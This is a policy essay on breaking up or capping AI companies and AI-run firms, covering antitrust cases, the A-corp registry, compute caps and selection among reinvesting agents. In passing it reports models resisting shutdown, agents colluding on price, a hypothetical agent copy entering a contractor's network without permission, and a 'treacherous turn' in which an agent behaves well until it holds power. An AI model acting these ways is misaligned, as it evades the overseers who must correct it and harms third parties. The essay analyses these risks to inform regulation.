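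The government's main argument for a sale was that nobody could police Google's conduct well enough. It warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways too difficult to detect, and presented evidence that Google had come up with new tactics whenever it dropped an old one. Judge Greene had seen the same pattern at AT&T. Brinkema gave this less weight, and held that courts do not order break-ups to ensure that a monopolist has no reason to reoffend. The European Commission, by contrast, has said that only a sale of part of Google's services would fix the same conduct (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*).

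The Justice Department said in September that it was still considering its options in the advertising case. Google is appealing too, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. The search case suggests that the new rules may need a lot of supervision, since Google and the government were still arguing in Mehta's court over how far his order reached more than a year after his ruling (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

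### Meta and the problem of time

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal competition law alongside the Justice Department, sued Meta in 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. It said Meta had a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning services people use to keep up with friends and family. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta was not a monopoly, because it now competed with video services such as TikTok and YouTube.

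MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the FTC has asked the D.C. Circuit to revive the case. Meta replies that friends' posts now make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's main feed and 5 percent of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, the two agencies have lost all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

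Judges have good reasons to prefer conduct rules to break-ups. They can amend a rule that turns out badly, but they can hardly put a divided company back together. They also have to match the remedy to the violation, and when the violation is an exclusive contract, a ban on such contracts is easier to justify than the forced sale of a browser.

Antitrust lawsuits are also slow. The government sued Google over search in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, and by the time Mehta chose a remedy, chatbots were a reason not to break the company up. A lawsuit against an AI developer would take about as long, and the delay would be a bigger problem because the industry changes faster. The government would also need to show that the developer had a monopoly and had broken the law to get or keep it, since size alone is still legal.

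### Separating the layers of the AI industry

A legislature can separate two lines of business without proving a violation. Congress divided the banking industry in 1933 without finding each bank guilty of misconduct, and it could divide the AI industry in the same way.

The AI industry has four main layers. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips that train and run AI models. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, fill data centres with these chips and rent out the computing power. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use that computing power to train models. The fourth layer is applications built on these models, such as coding assistants and customer service agents. Some companies work in several layers, and Google works in all four. It designs its own chips, rents out computing power, trains models and uses them in its search engine.

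Such companies raise the same worry that led to the AT&T settlement, that the owner of something every competitor needs will favour its own business. A cloud company with its own model could charge other developers more for computing power or make them wait for new chips. A developer could give its best model to one application company months before the rest. OpenAI gave a few businesses, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4 in 2023. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) cites this early access as something regulators should watch, especially where the favoured company has financial ties to the developer.

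Vipra and Korinek suggest breaking up AI companies only as a last resort. They would divide the companies by function, as the government did with AT&T, and they cite Glass-Steagall as a model for keeping the parts separate.

| Proposed rule | What it would keep apart | Who might have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies may not invest in model developers | Cloud and models | Microsoft, which has invested in OpenAI |
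| Investors in leading developers may not invest in computing power or in applications such as search | Models and the layers on either side | Google's parent company, Alphabet |
| Leading developers may not have exclusive control of the data needed for training | Models and data | A developer with sole rights to a large archive |
| Companies doing certain kinds of AI research may not use it commercially | Research and products | A laboratory that also sells a chatbot |

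These are brief illustrations, and the second would need much tighter drafting. Read literally, it would stop a pension fund with a small stake in Anthropic from owning any shares in Nvidia. The ban on cloud investment is clearer, but it would cut developers off from some of their largest backers. Microsoft had put about $10 billion into OpenAI by 2023. Developers might find the money elsewhere, or the smaller ones might drop out and leave the market more concentrated.

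*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, makes a broader case for applying the older law of railways, telephone networks and other utilities to the AI industry. Their proposals include structural separation between the industry's layers and a duty to serve customers on equal terms. The two tools can partly replace each other. If a cloud company had to treat every developer alike, and someone could check that it did, it would matter less whether the company owned a developer.

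Congress has considered a similar restriction for internet platforms. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act, introduced in the House in 2021, would have barred the largest platforms from owning businesses that gave them a conflict of interest with the companies that relied on them. A House committee narrowly approved it, but the full House never voted on it.

### Copying the model and dividing the rest

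A trained model is a file of numbers, so copying it costs almost nothing, unlike duplicating a refinery or a telephone switch. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a theoretical account of the AI industry, describes a model as something that does not wear out with use, although the supply of chips limits how many customers it can serve at once.

Suppose a developer has one leading model, a million chips and 4,000 employees, and a court divides it into two equal competitors. Each successor can have a full copy of the model but only 500,000 chips and about 2,000 people. On the first day, each could serve half of the old company's customers as well as before. But if the next model needs 600,000 chips for six months, neither successor could train it in that time without renting or buying more chips.

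Copying the model therefore solves only part of the problem. In Zhang and Zhang's theory, customers judge a model against its competitors, so a model loses value whenever someone else releases a better one, even if its own performance hasn't changed. The shared model might keep the successors competitive for a year. After that they would depend on chips, researchers and data, which a court would have to divide much as Greene divided the cables and manholes. People are the hardest to divide, because a court can assign an employee to a successor but cannot stop her from resigning. If the best research team all went to one successor, the other might never train a competitive model.

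If the successors start with copies of the same model, they share its flaws, so a trick that fools one company's agents would probably fool the other's. Each additional copy is also another target for thieves.

### A simulated dissolution

Customer data raises a different problem, because a model keeps traces of its training data. A court could divide a database of music and location records between a music company and a map company, but if both took a copy of a model trained on the whole database, each would still benefit from the other's records.

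Solanki and Creager (2024), in *Promoting User Data Autonomy During the Dissolution of a Monopolistic Firm*, tested a possible solution in which each customer decides which successor may use which part of their data. The successor then takes the old company's model and fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on only the data it is allowed to use. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Solanki and Creager hoped this forgetting would remove what the successor was not allowed to keep.

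They ran two kinds of test, each with one successor. In the first, the old company had a model that generated images in ten categories, either handwritten digits or small photographs, and the successor was allowed to use the data for only three. They generated 1,000 images per category and checked whether each showed what it should. In the second, the old company had a model that identified skills in a set of 30,000 résumés. The successor was allowed to use résumés with administrative skills but not those of software developers.

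The retain rate measures how well the new model did on the permitted material, and the forget rate measures how badly it did on the rest. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Test | How the successor made its model | Forget rate | Retain rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Trained from scratch | 0.962 | 0.955 |
| Digits | Fine-tuned the old company's model | 0.955 | 0.914 |
| Photographs | Trained from scratch | 0.918 | 0.266 |
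| Photographs | Fine-tuned the old company's model | 0.844 | 0.536 |
| Résumés | Trained from scratch | 0.946 | 0.805 |
| Résumés | Fine-tuned a general-purpose model | 0.937 | 0.901 |
| Résumés | Fine-tuned the old company's model | 0.917 | 0.964 |

For the simple digits, a successor did slightly better by training a new model from scratch. For the photographs, training from scratch produced a poor model, while fine-tuning kept nearly all of the old model's 0.544 accuracy on the permitted categories. The fine-tuned résumé model did better on administrative résumés than the old company's model, which scored 0.898. In every test, fine-tuning erased slightly less of what the old model had learned than the alternatives did.

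The results are encouraging for a court that wants to split a company by function, but the models were tiny by the standards of 2024, and Solanki and Creager call the simulation simple and stylised. Its measure of forgetting is also lenient. A model that can no longer recognise a developer's skills may still contain information about a particular developer that someone could extract, which would matter to the person who withheld the résumé. The method would also not help create two general-purpose competitors. A music company doesn't need a model that knows about maps, but two successors that both wanted to sell a model for every kind of work would need their models to forget as little as possible.

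### Would one successor take over again?

Vipra and Korinek think the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. Training is expensive and serving one more customer is cheap, so the largest developer has the lowest average cost. If a model costs $6 billion to train and has 100 million paying customers, training costs $60 per customer. If a court splits the developer and each half spends another $6 billion to train its next model for 50 million customers, training costs $120 per customer. Whichever successor first attracts more customers could charge less and attract still more.

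Data could have the same effect. In Zhang and Zhang's theory, a better model attracts more users, whose feedback improves it further. If companies learn from this feedback faster than it goes out of date, then even among equal competitors a small lead emerges and grows until one company has nearly the whole market. If the feedback goes out of date faster, they can stay level. A court would want to know which case applies to the industry, and a theoretical model cannot settle that. Economides made a similar argument about Microsoft. When a product becomes more useful as more people use it, one company tends to get far ahead even if nobody cheats, so a split might have to be repeated.

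Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argued in 2025 that AI is not a natural monopoly. The industry's recent history supports them. Vipra and Korinek called OpenAI the clear leader in mid-2023, but more than three years later it shares the lead with Anthropic and Google, even though all three have very high training costs. Vipra and Korinek also expected strong competition among models slightly behind the best. The market may be large enough to pay for several expensive models.

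If Salib and Goldstein are right, the companies created by a break-up could survive on their own, but there would be less reason to create them. A break-up makes the most sense if a developer has a lasting monopoly that comes from something other than low costs, such as its control of the cloud. Separating the cloud business from the model business would then address the cause, and the market could determine the number of developers.

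### Competition and safety

Competition usually lowers prices, but among developers of powerful AI it may also reduce caution. Vipra and Korinek explain that developers who fear being overtaken may skimp on safety research and release models too early, and that governments can monitor a few developers more easily than many. But they also warn that a company with monopoly profits can buy more computing power and may reach dangerous capabilities sooner, and that it has more money to influence its regulators.

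A split would also turn some internal decisions into agreements between competitors. One company can decide to delay a risky model by six months. If two successors agreed to the same delay, they might be breaking competition law, which can prohibit competitors from jointly holding back products. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of being sued under competition law may already discourage developers from testing each other's models, sharing accident reports or agreeing to pause. Felstead proposes new legislation or official guidance to protect this kind of cooperation. A break-up decree could include similar protection, as long as the successors could not use it to fix prices.

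The risk of a race between AI developers depends on how a court divides the company. If it splits one developer into two, it adds a competitor trying to train the best model. If it separates a cloud company from its model business, the number of developers stays the same at first, though cheaper access to computing power might later bring in more. Separation by layer is therefore the safer choice for anyone worried about racing.

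### Keeping AI-run firms out of some businesses

One form of structural separation would be a law that stops companies that build AI agents from also owning the firms those agents run. Without such a law, a developer whose agents managed thousands of independent delivery firms could learn which routes made money and then open its own firm on the best ones. Vipra and Korinek describe a similar problem at Amazon, which charges sellers commission and uses their data to compete with them.

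The other approach would bar AI-run firms from critical sectors, such as electricity, water or banking, where a mistake or a hostile decision could harm many people. Vipra and Korinek would instead hold an AI system that gives financial advice or helps teach children to the same licensing and liability standards as a person. Such a conduct rule would let an AI-run water company operate if it met the standards. A ban would be easier to justify where a single failure could be catastrophic, or where officials could not quickly take over if they had to switch off the agents.

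American airline law is a useful precedent for keeping one kind of owner out of a sector. US citizens must hold at least 75 percent of an American airline's voting shares, its president and at least two thirds of its directors must be citizens, and citizens must actually control the company. A law on AI-run firms would need a similar requirement of actual control, because a firm could satisfy any rule about job titles by appointing a human president who approved whatever an AI agent recommended.

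"Actual control" is harder to establish for software, because no document records the share of decisions that agents make the way a passport records nationality, and that share can rise a little every month. A law could list the decisions that people must make themselves, such as when to cut off a district's power or whom to refuse a loan. It would also need to specify how much time and information those people must have, because someone who approves 400 decisions an hour is not really making them.

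A law that bans AI-run firms from a sector would also have to define the sector. Suppose a power company run by people buys its forecasts, maintenance schedules and trading decisions from an AI-run supplier and follows nearly all of them. A ban that covers only power companies would have little effect here, but one that covers all their suppliers may also exclude an AI-run firm that cleans the offices. A workable rule would probably cover suppliers whose instructions the power company could not safely ignore for a day or two.

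Finally, lawmakers would have to decide what happens to a firm that becomes AI-run while it is already in a protected sector. A hospital might hand over its rotas to AI, then its purchasing, then its admissions, without applying for permission to do anything new. The regulator would need regular reports on who makes which decisions, and a deadline by which the hospital must either put people back in charge or sell.

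## What would a cap on an AI-run firm measure, and what would count as one firm?

A size cap needs a quantity that someone can count and a rule for deciding whose holdings to add together. Past limits often failed on one of these points. Merrill Lynch had $875 billion in assets but few deposits, so buying it barely raised Bank of America's share of deposits, which was what the cap limited. Standard Oil's owners avoided state limits on capital by forming more companies. Both problems are worse with AI-run firms, because they can rent nearly everything they use and copy the agents that manage them.

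### Five ways to measure one firm

Suppose an AI-run firm designs buildings and manages their construction. It owns $5 million in cash and equipment. Each year it charges its clients $450 million in fees, spends $400 million renting computing power, and passes most of the difference to its owner. Its agents also decide how to spend $2 billion a year of the clients' money on contractors and materials. Whether the firm complies with a $100 million cap depends on what the cap covers.

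| What the cap covers | The firm's figure | Result under a $100 million cap | Who could count it, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets owned | $5 million | Well within it | Auditors, every quarter or year |
| Computing power used | $400 million a year | 4 times over | Cloud providers, every hour |
| Revenue | $450 million a year | 4.5 times over | Tax authorities, every quarter or year |
| Money its agents may commit | $2 billion a year | 20 times over | Banks and payment firms, at every payment |
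| Market share | 0.1 percent, if the country spends $2 trillion a year on construction | Needs a percentage instead | A competition authority, after a long study |

Assets are the easiest of these to audit. A regulator could average them over two quarters, as the Federal Reserve did with Wells Fargo, so that a large sum passing through for a day would barely change the figure. But an asset cap would still let this firm direct $2 billion of other people's money. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Cowen and Pearson's essay about AI agents that nobody controls, describes a similar gap in bank regulation. In 2008, losses on derivatives showed that many banks with enough capital on paper were badly exposed. Cowen and Pearson expect an agent's true financial position to be at least as hard to establish as a bank's.

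Cloud providers already meter computing power to bill for it, but choosing a unit for a cap is difficult. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025), a chapter of an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, cites a study that found the cost of the same computing performance falling about 30 percent a year. At that rate, a spending cap of $100 million would allow nearly three times as much computing after three years. A cap on the number of calculations would not loosen as prices fall, but that number is a poor measure of economic power. A laboratory that simulates proteins may run an enormous number of calculations and have little economic power, while an AI agent on a few servers could manage a pension fund.

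*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests a different cap, on how much agency developers may build into an AI system, much as governments limit emissions. Agency is roughly a system's capacity to act on its own, and regulators would first need an agreed way to measure it. Even with such a cap, a firm could run 10,000 agents that each fell just below it.

Revenue is familiar to tax authorities, but the amount depends on how a firm writes its contracts. If the construction firm buys steel and resells it to clients, the price of the steel usually counts as its revenue. If it merely arranges the purchase, only its fee counts. The firm could therefore report $450 million or well over $2 billion for much the same work. Banks once added revenue to their securities subsidiaries so that a percentage limit would allow more of the restricted business, whereas a fixed cap would give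 firms a reason to report less revenue. A revenue cap would also miss an investment firm that held billions in assets and sold nothing.

The money that agents may commit is the measure closest to the original worry, because it includes resources that a firm controls without owning. Banks and payment firms could check it as each payment goes through, but they would need a running total, since 100,000 payments of $10,000 come to $1 billion. If the construction firm has 40 clients who each give it $50 million to spend, no client's bank sees anything near the cap, so someone would have to add up the figures from all the banks. Even then, the total would leave out spending by clients who make their own payments but always follow the agent's advice.

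A market-share cap suits bank deposits because every insured bank reports them and the law defines the market. In other industries, the market's definition can be disputed, as it was in the Federal Trade Commission's five-year case against Meta. The construction firm has 0.1 percent of all building work, but it might have 40 percent of hospital design in one state. A share cap would also miss a firm with 1 percent of each of 500 markets.

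A cap on money committed, with a second cap on computing power, would probably work best. A firm could reduce its commitments by only giving advice, but it would still need computing power to give that advice to thousands of clients.

### Counting copies

Suppose the law lets each AI-run firm commit no more than $100 million a year. The owner of the construction firm divides it into 20 companies, each managed by a copy of the same agent and each directing $100 million a year. Every company complies, but the owner still controls $2 billion a year. Standard Oil's owners did something similar, but they had to recruit managers for each company, and human managers can quarrel or leave to start a rival. The construction firm's owner can copy the agent instead of recruiting managers.

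In *How to Count AIs* (2026), the law professor Yonathan Arbel, Goldstein and Salib examine the problem of telling agents apart. They imagine a householder who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another developer's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents, which vanish when the job ends. Three months later the FBI calls, because one of these agents has used a defence contractor's network without permission.

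It is hard to count the agents involved. Counting by model would treat every copy of the assistant as one agent, while counting by conversation could produce thousands in an afternoon. An agent can also change piece by piece, as its developer updates the model and its user changes the instructions, until nothing of the original is left.

Arbel and colleagues argue that the law should draw the boundary around shared goals, using the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If people blame Anna whenever either twin misbehaves, and Betty does not care what happens to Anna, then punishing Anna does nothing to restrain Betty. The law therefore has to tell them apart. But if each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna might confess to Betty's offences, or transfer her own assets to Betty before a court could seize them. The law then has to treat the two as one.

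Twins like the second pair would get around a cap. If each may hold $100 million, they hold $200 million between them, and it makes no difference to either which one holds it. Human business partners usually care who holds the money, so hiding wealth with each other is risky. Copies of an agent might not care, although this probably varies between models. Arbel and colleagues report that Palisade Research found in 2025 that several models resisted shutdown more often when the prompt stated that the computer held their only copy. This suggests that the existence of other copies made a difference to those models, but it is weak evidence about how copies would treat each other's money.

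### A control test for copied managers

A regulator would naturally start with owners. According to *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), an AI cannot set up a corporation under existing rules without legal persons to oversee it, although it might in theory create a partnership or limited liability company with no legal person behind it. So there will usually be an owner. If one person owns all 20 construction companies, a rule that adds together companies under common ownership is enough to count them as one firm.

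That rule fails if 20 investors each own one company and let the same agent manage them all, because no shares or votes connect the companies. In 2007 the Federal Reserve decided that the form of Bank of America's shareholding in Countrywide did not give it control. Under a similar test, these 20 companies would also count as separate.

The regulator could instead count all firms that use the same model as one firm. But thousands of unrelated bakeries might rent the same model from one developer, and this rule would treat them as one firm even though nobody runs them all. A rule that covered only agents with identical instructions would be too narrow, because a firm could escape it by changing one word of the instructions.

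A better test would be who can move the resources. If one agent, or one person instructing several agents, can shift money, customers or computing power among the 20 companies, they should count as one firm. The bakeries would stay separate because no bakery's agent can spend another bakery's money. The developer of the bakeries' shared model is a harder case because it can update or withdraw that model. The test could ignore that general power but count any power to direct a particular firm's spending.

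Some firms would act together without anyone controlling them all. Cowen and Pearson cite an Anthropic account of agents that competed on price in a simulated market and ended up colluding, both when they had a private channel and when they could only match each other's public prices. A control test would rightly treat such firms as separate, so competition law would have to deal with them.

### The A-corp and its registry

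Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp partly to avoid having to count agents. Agents would run it, and it could own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Its human owners would have to disclose their identities. A change of owner would take effect only once it was publicly recorded, as with the sale of a house.

Each A-corp would have a digital certificate tied to a secret cryptographic key. The owner would give the key to a managing agent, and the law would treat anything signed with it as the A-corp's own act. The managing agent could give other agents narrower permissions. One copy might be allowed to inspect a network but not change it, and another to spend up to $100. A supplier would check the signature and the permission, and would not need to know whether it had dealt with the same copy the day before.

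A public registry would list each A-corp, its owners and its public key, which anyone could use to check a signature. The registry could also record limits on what an agent may do. An agent might be able to commit the A-corp to no more than $10,000, trade only certain kinds of asset, or act only until a certain date. A payment above the limit would fail, as it would on a credit card. Web browsers already use similar certificates billions of times a day to check that websites are genuine.

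Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough people would use A-corps voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with its operator, and a money launderer prefers partners who ask no questions. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents to present their credentials in any economically significant dealing, and require businesses to check them, much as banks must check who their customers are. A business that did not check might share liability for harm the agent caused. A lighter version of the law could apply only to fields such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

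They expect each A-corp to develop consistent goals on its own. A managing agent that gave full access to an agent with different goals could lose everything the A-corp owned, and an A-corp that kept making this mistake would run out of money for computing power. This is a plausible explanation of why the agents within one A-corp would share goals, but it doesn't settle when two A-corps should count as one firm.

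The registry would make that question easier to answer because it would show which A-corps had the same owner. It would also need to show which had the same managing agent, and to keep a running total for each group. The proposal's $10,000 limit restricts an agent's authority within an A-corp and does not cap what the A-corp can own or spend overall.

In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues think the cost of registering and funding each A-corp would discourage agents from creating a new one for every copy. They point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T had 22 wholly owned local companies before its break-up, and Standard Oil had more subsidiaries. A cap would give firms a reason to split, and 20 registrations would cost very little for a firm that spends $400 million a year on computing power. Cowen and Pearson add that extra companies would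 be less of a burden to an agent that has no internal operations for them to disrupt.

### Licences that grow with a good record

Arbel and colleagues discuss size limits only briefly, in reply to the objection that A-corps might come to own much of the economy. They suggest voters could choose a licensing system that ties an A-corp's size to its record of trustworthiness. They also mention taxing A-corps, keeping AI out of critical sectors and requiring variety in how developers train their models.

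They do not explain how the licences would work. One version might let a new A-corp commit $1 million a year, then $10 million after two years without a serious breach, and $100 million after five. An A-corp near the top would have a lot to lose from breaking the law, as Wells Fargo did under its asset cap. The low starting limit would also reduce the damage new A-corps did when they went wrong.

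Regulators would need to review an A-corp again after any change of model. Otherwise someone could buy an A-corp with five clean years and a $100 million licence and install a different agent on the first day. Making the A-corp start again from the lowest level would be too strict, because developers release new models so often that few A-corps would reach the top. It would be more practical to lower its limit until it passed the review.

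A good record might also be deceptive. AI safety researchers worry about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well only until it is powerful enough to pursue other goals. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts could confiscate an A-corp's assets, and that an agent with a lawful way to build up resources has less reason to rebel. Their argument is about A-corps in general and is less reassuring for size licences, because an agent waiting for more power would have a strong reason to keep its record clean until it had the largest licence.

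### When a penalty misses the agent

Cowen and Pearson's main objection is what they call the incidence problem. A decision comes from some combination of a model, software and stored information, while the law punishes a company or an account. An agent could act without using its A-corp's certificate, or share its key so widely that a signature no longer identified anyone. It could also work through several A-corps. If it managed 20 of equal size and a court closed one, it would keep 95 percent of its resources.

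In an ordinary company, the people with a stake in it feel the penalty and try to avoid the next one. An A-corp would also have human owners, and for a cap, that is the best answer to the objection. A court could fine the owner who profited when the firm exceeded the cap, whichever agent was responsible.

This answer does not help with what Cowen and Pearson call untethered agents, which nobody can usefully trace to a responsible person or organisation. An agent might be untethered because its creator died or its official owner is a shell company with no money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent could keep running after its operator had lost interest, if it earned money and bought its own computing power. The A-corp plan needs an owner to put on the register, and there would be nobody to name.

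Cowen and Pearson explore whether untethered agents should have to hold capital, so that misconduct would cost them something. Such a minimum can conflict with a cap on assets. The legal scholar Steven Shavell showed that the threat of a lawsuit deters someone only up to the value of the assets a court can seize. If a construction firm with $5 million in assets owes $200 million for a collapsed building, its assets cover 2.5 percent of the damage. A strict cap on assets would keep every AI-run firm in this position. A cap on commitments avoids this, because the law could also require a firm to hold more capital or buy insurance as its commitments grow.

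### Enforcement through suppliers

A government that cannot enforce rules against an agent can still enforce them against the companies the agent depends on. Cowen and Pearson describe an approach in which cloud providers would rent computing power only to registered agents, and anyone who dealt with an unregistered agent could be liable for what it did. They borrow a comparison to maritime law from Shruti Rajagopalan of George Mason University's Mercatus Center. A ship with no nationality is open to enforcement for that reason alone, and law-abiding suppliers could similarly turn away any agent that could not show a registration.

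Enforcing a cap would also require suppliers to report how much each firm used. If the construction firm rented $40 million of computing power from each of ten cloud providers, none of them would know that it was over a $100 million limit. The regulator would have to combine their reports, apply the control test and tell the providers when to stop supplying the firm.

James Broughel, who reviewed the essay, defends this kind of enforcement in principle. It has a bad reputation in the United States because of Operation Choke Point, which the Justice Department began in 2013 and ended in 2017. Officials pressed banks to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other lawful businesses. Broughel thinks the mistake was the choice of target. He would accept the method if a law openly authorised it and it dealt with conduct that nobody defends. A size cap would struggle to meet the second condition,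 because it would apply to firms that had done nothing wrong and that many people would defend.

He objects that the method mostly misses the agents it is meant for. An untethered agent might use private hardware, stolen credentials or cryptocurrency, and the costs of complying would fall on agents that are already fairly law-abiding. Cowen and Pearson concede much of this. Broughel adds that banking rules have the same weakness but are still worth having if they improve behaviour at the margin. He also suggests a small fee on each agent transaction, which would be trivial for ordinary users but expensive for anyone making millions of abusive ones.

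Some developers want agents to need fewer large suppliers. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes a system in which agents would hold their own digital wallets and rent computing power directly from many separate owners, without a bank or central cloud provider. If such a system grew large, regulators would have far fewer places to enforce a cap. Cowen and Pearson think most agents would still want to stay within the law, because agents need hardware and energy that people sell for ordinary money, and because wealth outside the legal system is hard to use for buying property or enforcing contracts.

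Broughel's criticism weakens a plan for controlling rogue agents more than it weakens a size cap, because a cap concerns firms that are already large. If a high-end AI chip rents for $2 an hour, $400 million pays for about 23,000 chips running all year. A firm would struggle to hide that much demand, and a construction firm also needs permits, insurers and contractors.

Registering abroad would not necessarily help a large firm avoid a cap either. The law professor Lynn LoPucki has warned that companies run by algorithms could move to whichever country regulated them least, much as American corporations once moved to New Jersey. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could require companies to follow the rules to get access to American customers and computing power.

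### Existing proposals to cap computing power

Two proposals from 2025 would put absolute limits on computing power, although their purpose is to prevent AI that no one can control. Both count floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that AI chips perform. *Keep the Future Human* contains one proposal, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the other, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

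| | Keep the Future Human | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit | 10²⁷ FLOP in total behind any AI output, and 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation | 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model, and 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing one |
| Closer supervision | Reports above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | Advance approval and monitoring of training above 10²² FLOP |
| Verification | Quarterly estimates at first, and later cryptographic proof from the chips | Inspectors on site, and a register of chips updated every 90 days |

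The limits differ so much partly because Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They set their training limit slightly below the computing power used to train some models near the state of the art in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, because nobody knows how much would be dangerous.

Aguirre would rely on security features inside the chips. The time a chip took to answer a signed message could show roughly where it was, because the reply cannot travel faster than light. Chips could also be built to connect only to others on an approved list, or to stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their licences. He argues that only a few large companies would need to cooperate, because so few make advanced chips. Scher and colleagues are less confident about the chips already in use. They think reliable versions of these features could take two to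 five years to develop, and would send inspectors in the meantime.

Their draft also has a rule for which chips count together. Chips belong to the same group if they are in the same place, are linked by a very fast connection or work together on the same task. Any group with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be at a declared site, and countries could not divide a group to get below that threshold. A control test for AI-run firms could likewise treat companies as one firm when they operate together, regardless of who owns them.

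The two limits in the draft reinforce each other. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the level at which training requires approval, and two years to reach the level at which it is banned. A group of chips small enough to go undeclared is therefore too slow to be much of a threat. A law on AI-run firms could copy this by requiring firms to register at a small fraction of the cap, so that no unregistered firm could reach the cap before someone noticed.

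Neither proposal would restrict the construction firm. Its 23,000 chips, if they were H100s, could perform about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Aguirre's operating limit applies to each AI system separately, and even if all the chips ran a single system, they would reach less than a quarter of it. Under the draft treaty, the firm could rent as many monitored chips as it liked to run existing models. Whoever enforced a cap on firms could still use a register of chips, provided it also recorded who was renting them.

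A fixed limit on computing power becomes less restrictive as software improves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, reaching the same level after three years would take 1/27 of the computation. The draft treaty would ban much of the research behind these gains, and would let the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

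## Would a cap stop AI agents with open-ended goals from outgrowing the rest?

A cap on each firm would stop any single AI-run firm from outgrowing the others, but with a cap alone, one owner or one kind of agent could still end up with most of the economy. A firm that reaches its cap keeps earning money, and if that money goes into new firms under the same control, the group grows as fast as it would have without a cap.

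### The selection argument in numbers

Suppose two AI-run delivery firms each start with 1 unit of resources and earn 20 percent a year on whatever they hold. The growth firm has an open-ended goal and reinvests all its profit, so it grows 20 percent a year. The dividend firm has a bounded goal. It pays half its profit to its owner, who spends the money, and it grows 10 percent a year. After *t* years,

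growth firm's share = 1.2ᵗ / (1.2ᵗ + 1.1ᵗ)

After 20 years the growth firm holds 38.3 units and the dividend firm 6.7, so the growth firm has 85 percent of the total. It got there without delivering parcels better, breaking a law or buying its rival. Now suppose the law caps every firm at 10 units.

| Year | Sizes without a cap (growth, dividend) | Growth firm's share | Sizes with a cap of 10 | Growth firm's share |
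|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 and 2.6 | 70 percent | 6.2 and 2.6 | 70 percent |
| 13 | 10.7 and 3.5 | 76 percent | 10 and 3.5 | 74 percent |
| 20 | 38.3 and 6.7 | 85 percent | 10 and 6.7 | 60 percent |
| 25 | 95.4 and 10.8 | 90 percent | 10 and 10 | 50 percent |

The growth firm reaches the cap in year 13, and the dividend firm catches up by year 25. The cap has no effect for the first 12 years, when the growth firm builds most of its lead. A cap of 5 would stop its growth in year 9, and the dividend firm would catch up in year 17.

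### What the argument assumes

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier versions of the selection argument by the AI researchers Dan Hendrycks and Paul Christiano. Every version holds only if some firms reinvest more than others for many years.

No firm can grow at 20 percent a year forever, because even one that began at a thousandth the size of an economy growing at 3 percent would overtake the whole economy in year 46. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios like Kulveit's, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If the growth firm's advantage lasted five years and both firms then grew at the same rate, its share would stay at 61 percent.

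Competition should also cut the returns. Cowen and Pearson point out that an advantage shared by every agent gives none of them an edge, because agents competing for the same customers push down the price of their work and push up the price of computing power. But lower returns would only slow selection, not end it. If both firms earned 6 percent instead of 20, the growth firm would grow 6 percent a year and the dividend firm 3 percent, and after 20 years the growth firm would still have 64 percent of the two firms' combined total.

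For agents with open-ended goals to outgrow the rest, their goals also have to stay the same. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options from five language models, varying only the task in which each choice came up, such as writing a news article or a school essay. The models' broad priorities held, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another, such as lives in different regions, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. How strongly an agent pursues growth might also vary with its task. That would make selection among models less predictable, but a firm's owner can keep the firm's instructions and reinvestment policy fixed while replacing the model.

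If the owner of the dividend firm put her payments into other firms that also earned 20 percent and reinvested everything, her total after 20 years would be 38.3 units, the same as the growth firm's. Selection therefore favours whoever controls the total and never spends it, whether that is a human investor or an AI agent. But people usually spend some of their wealth, divide it among their children or give it away, while an agent with an open-ended goal might do none of these.

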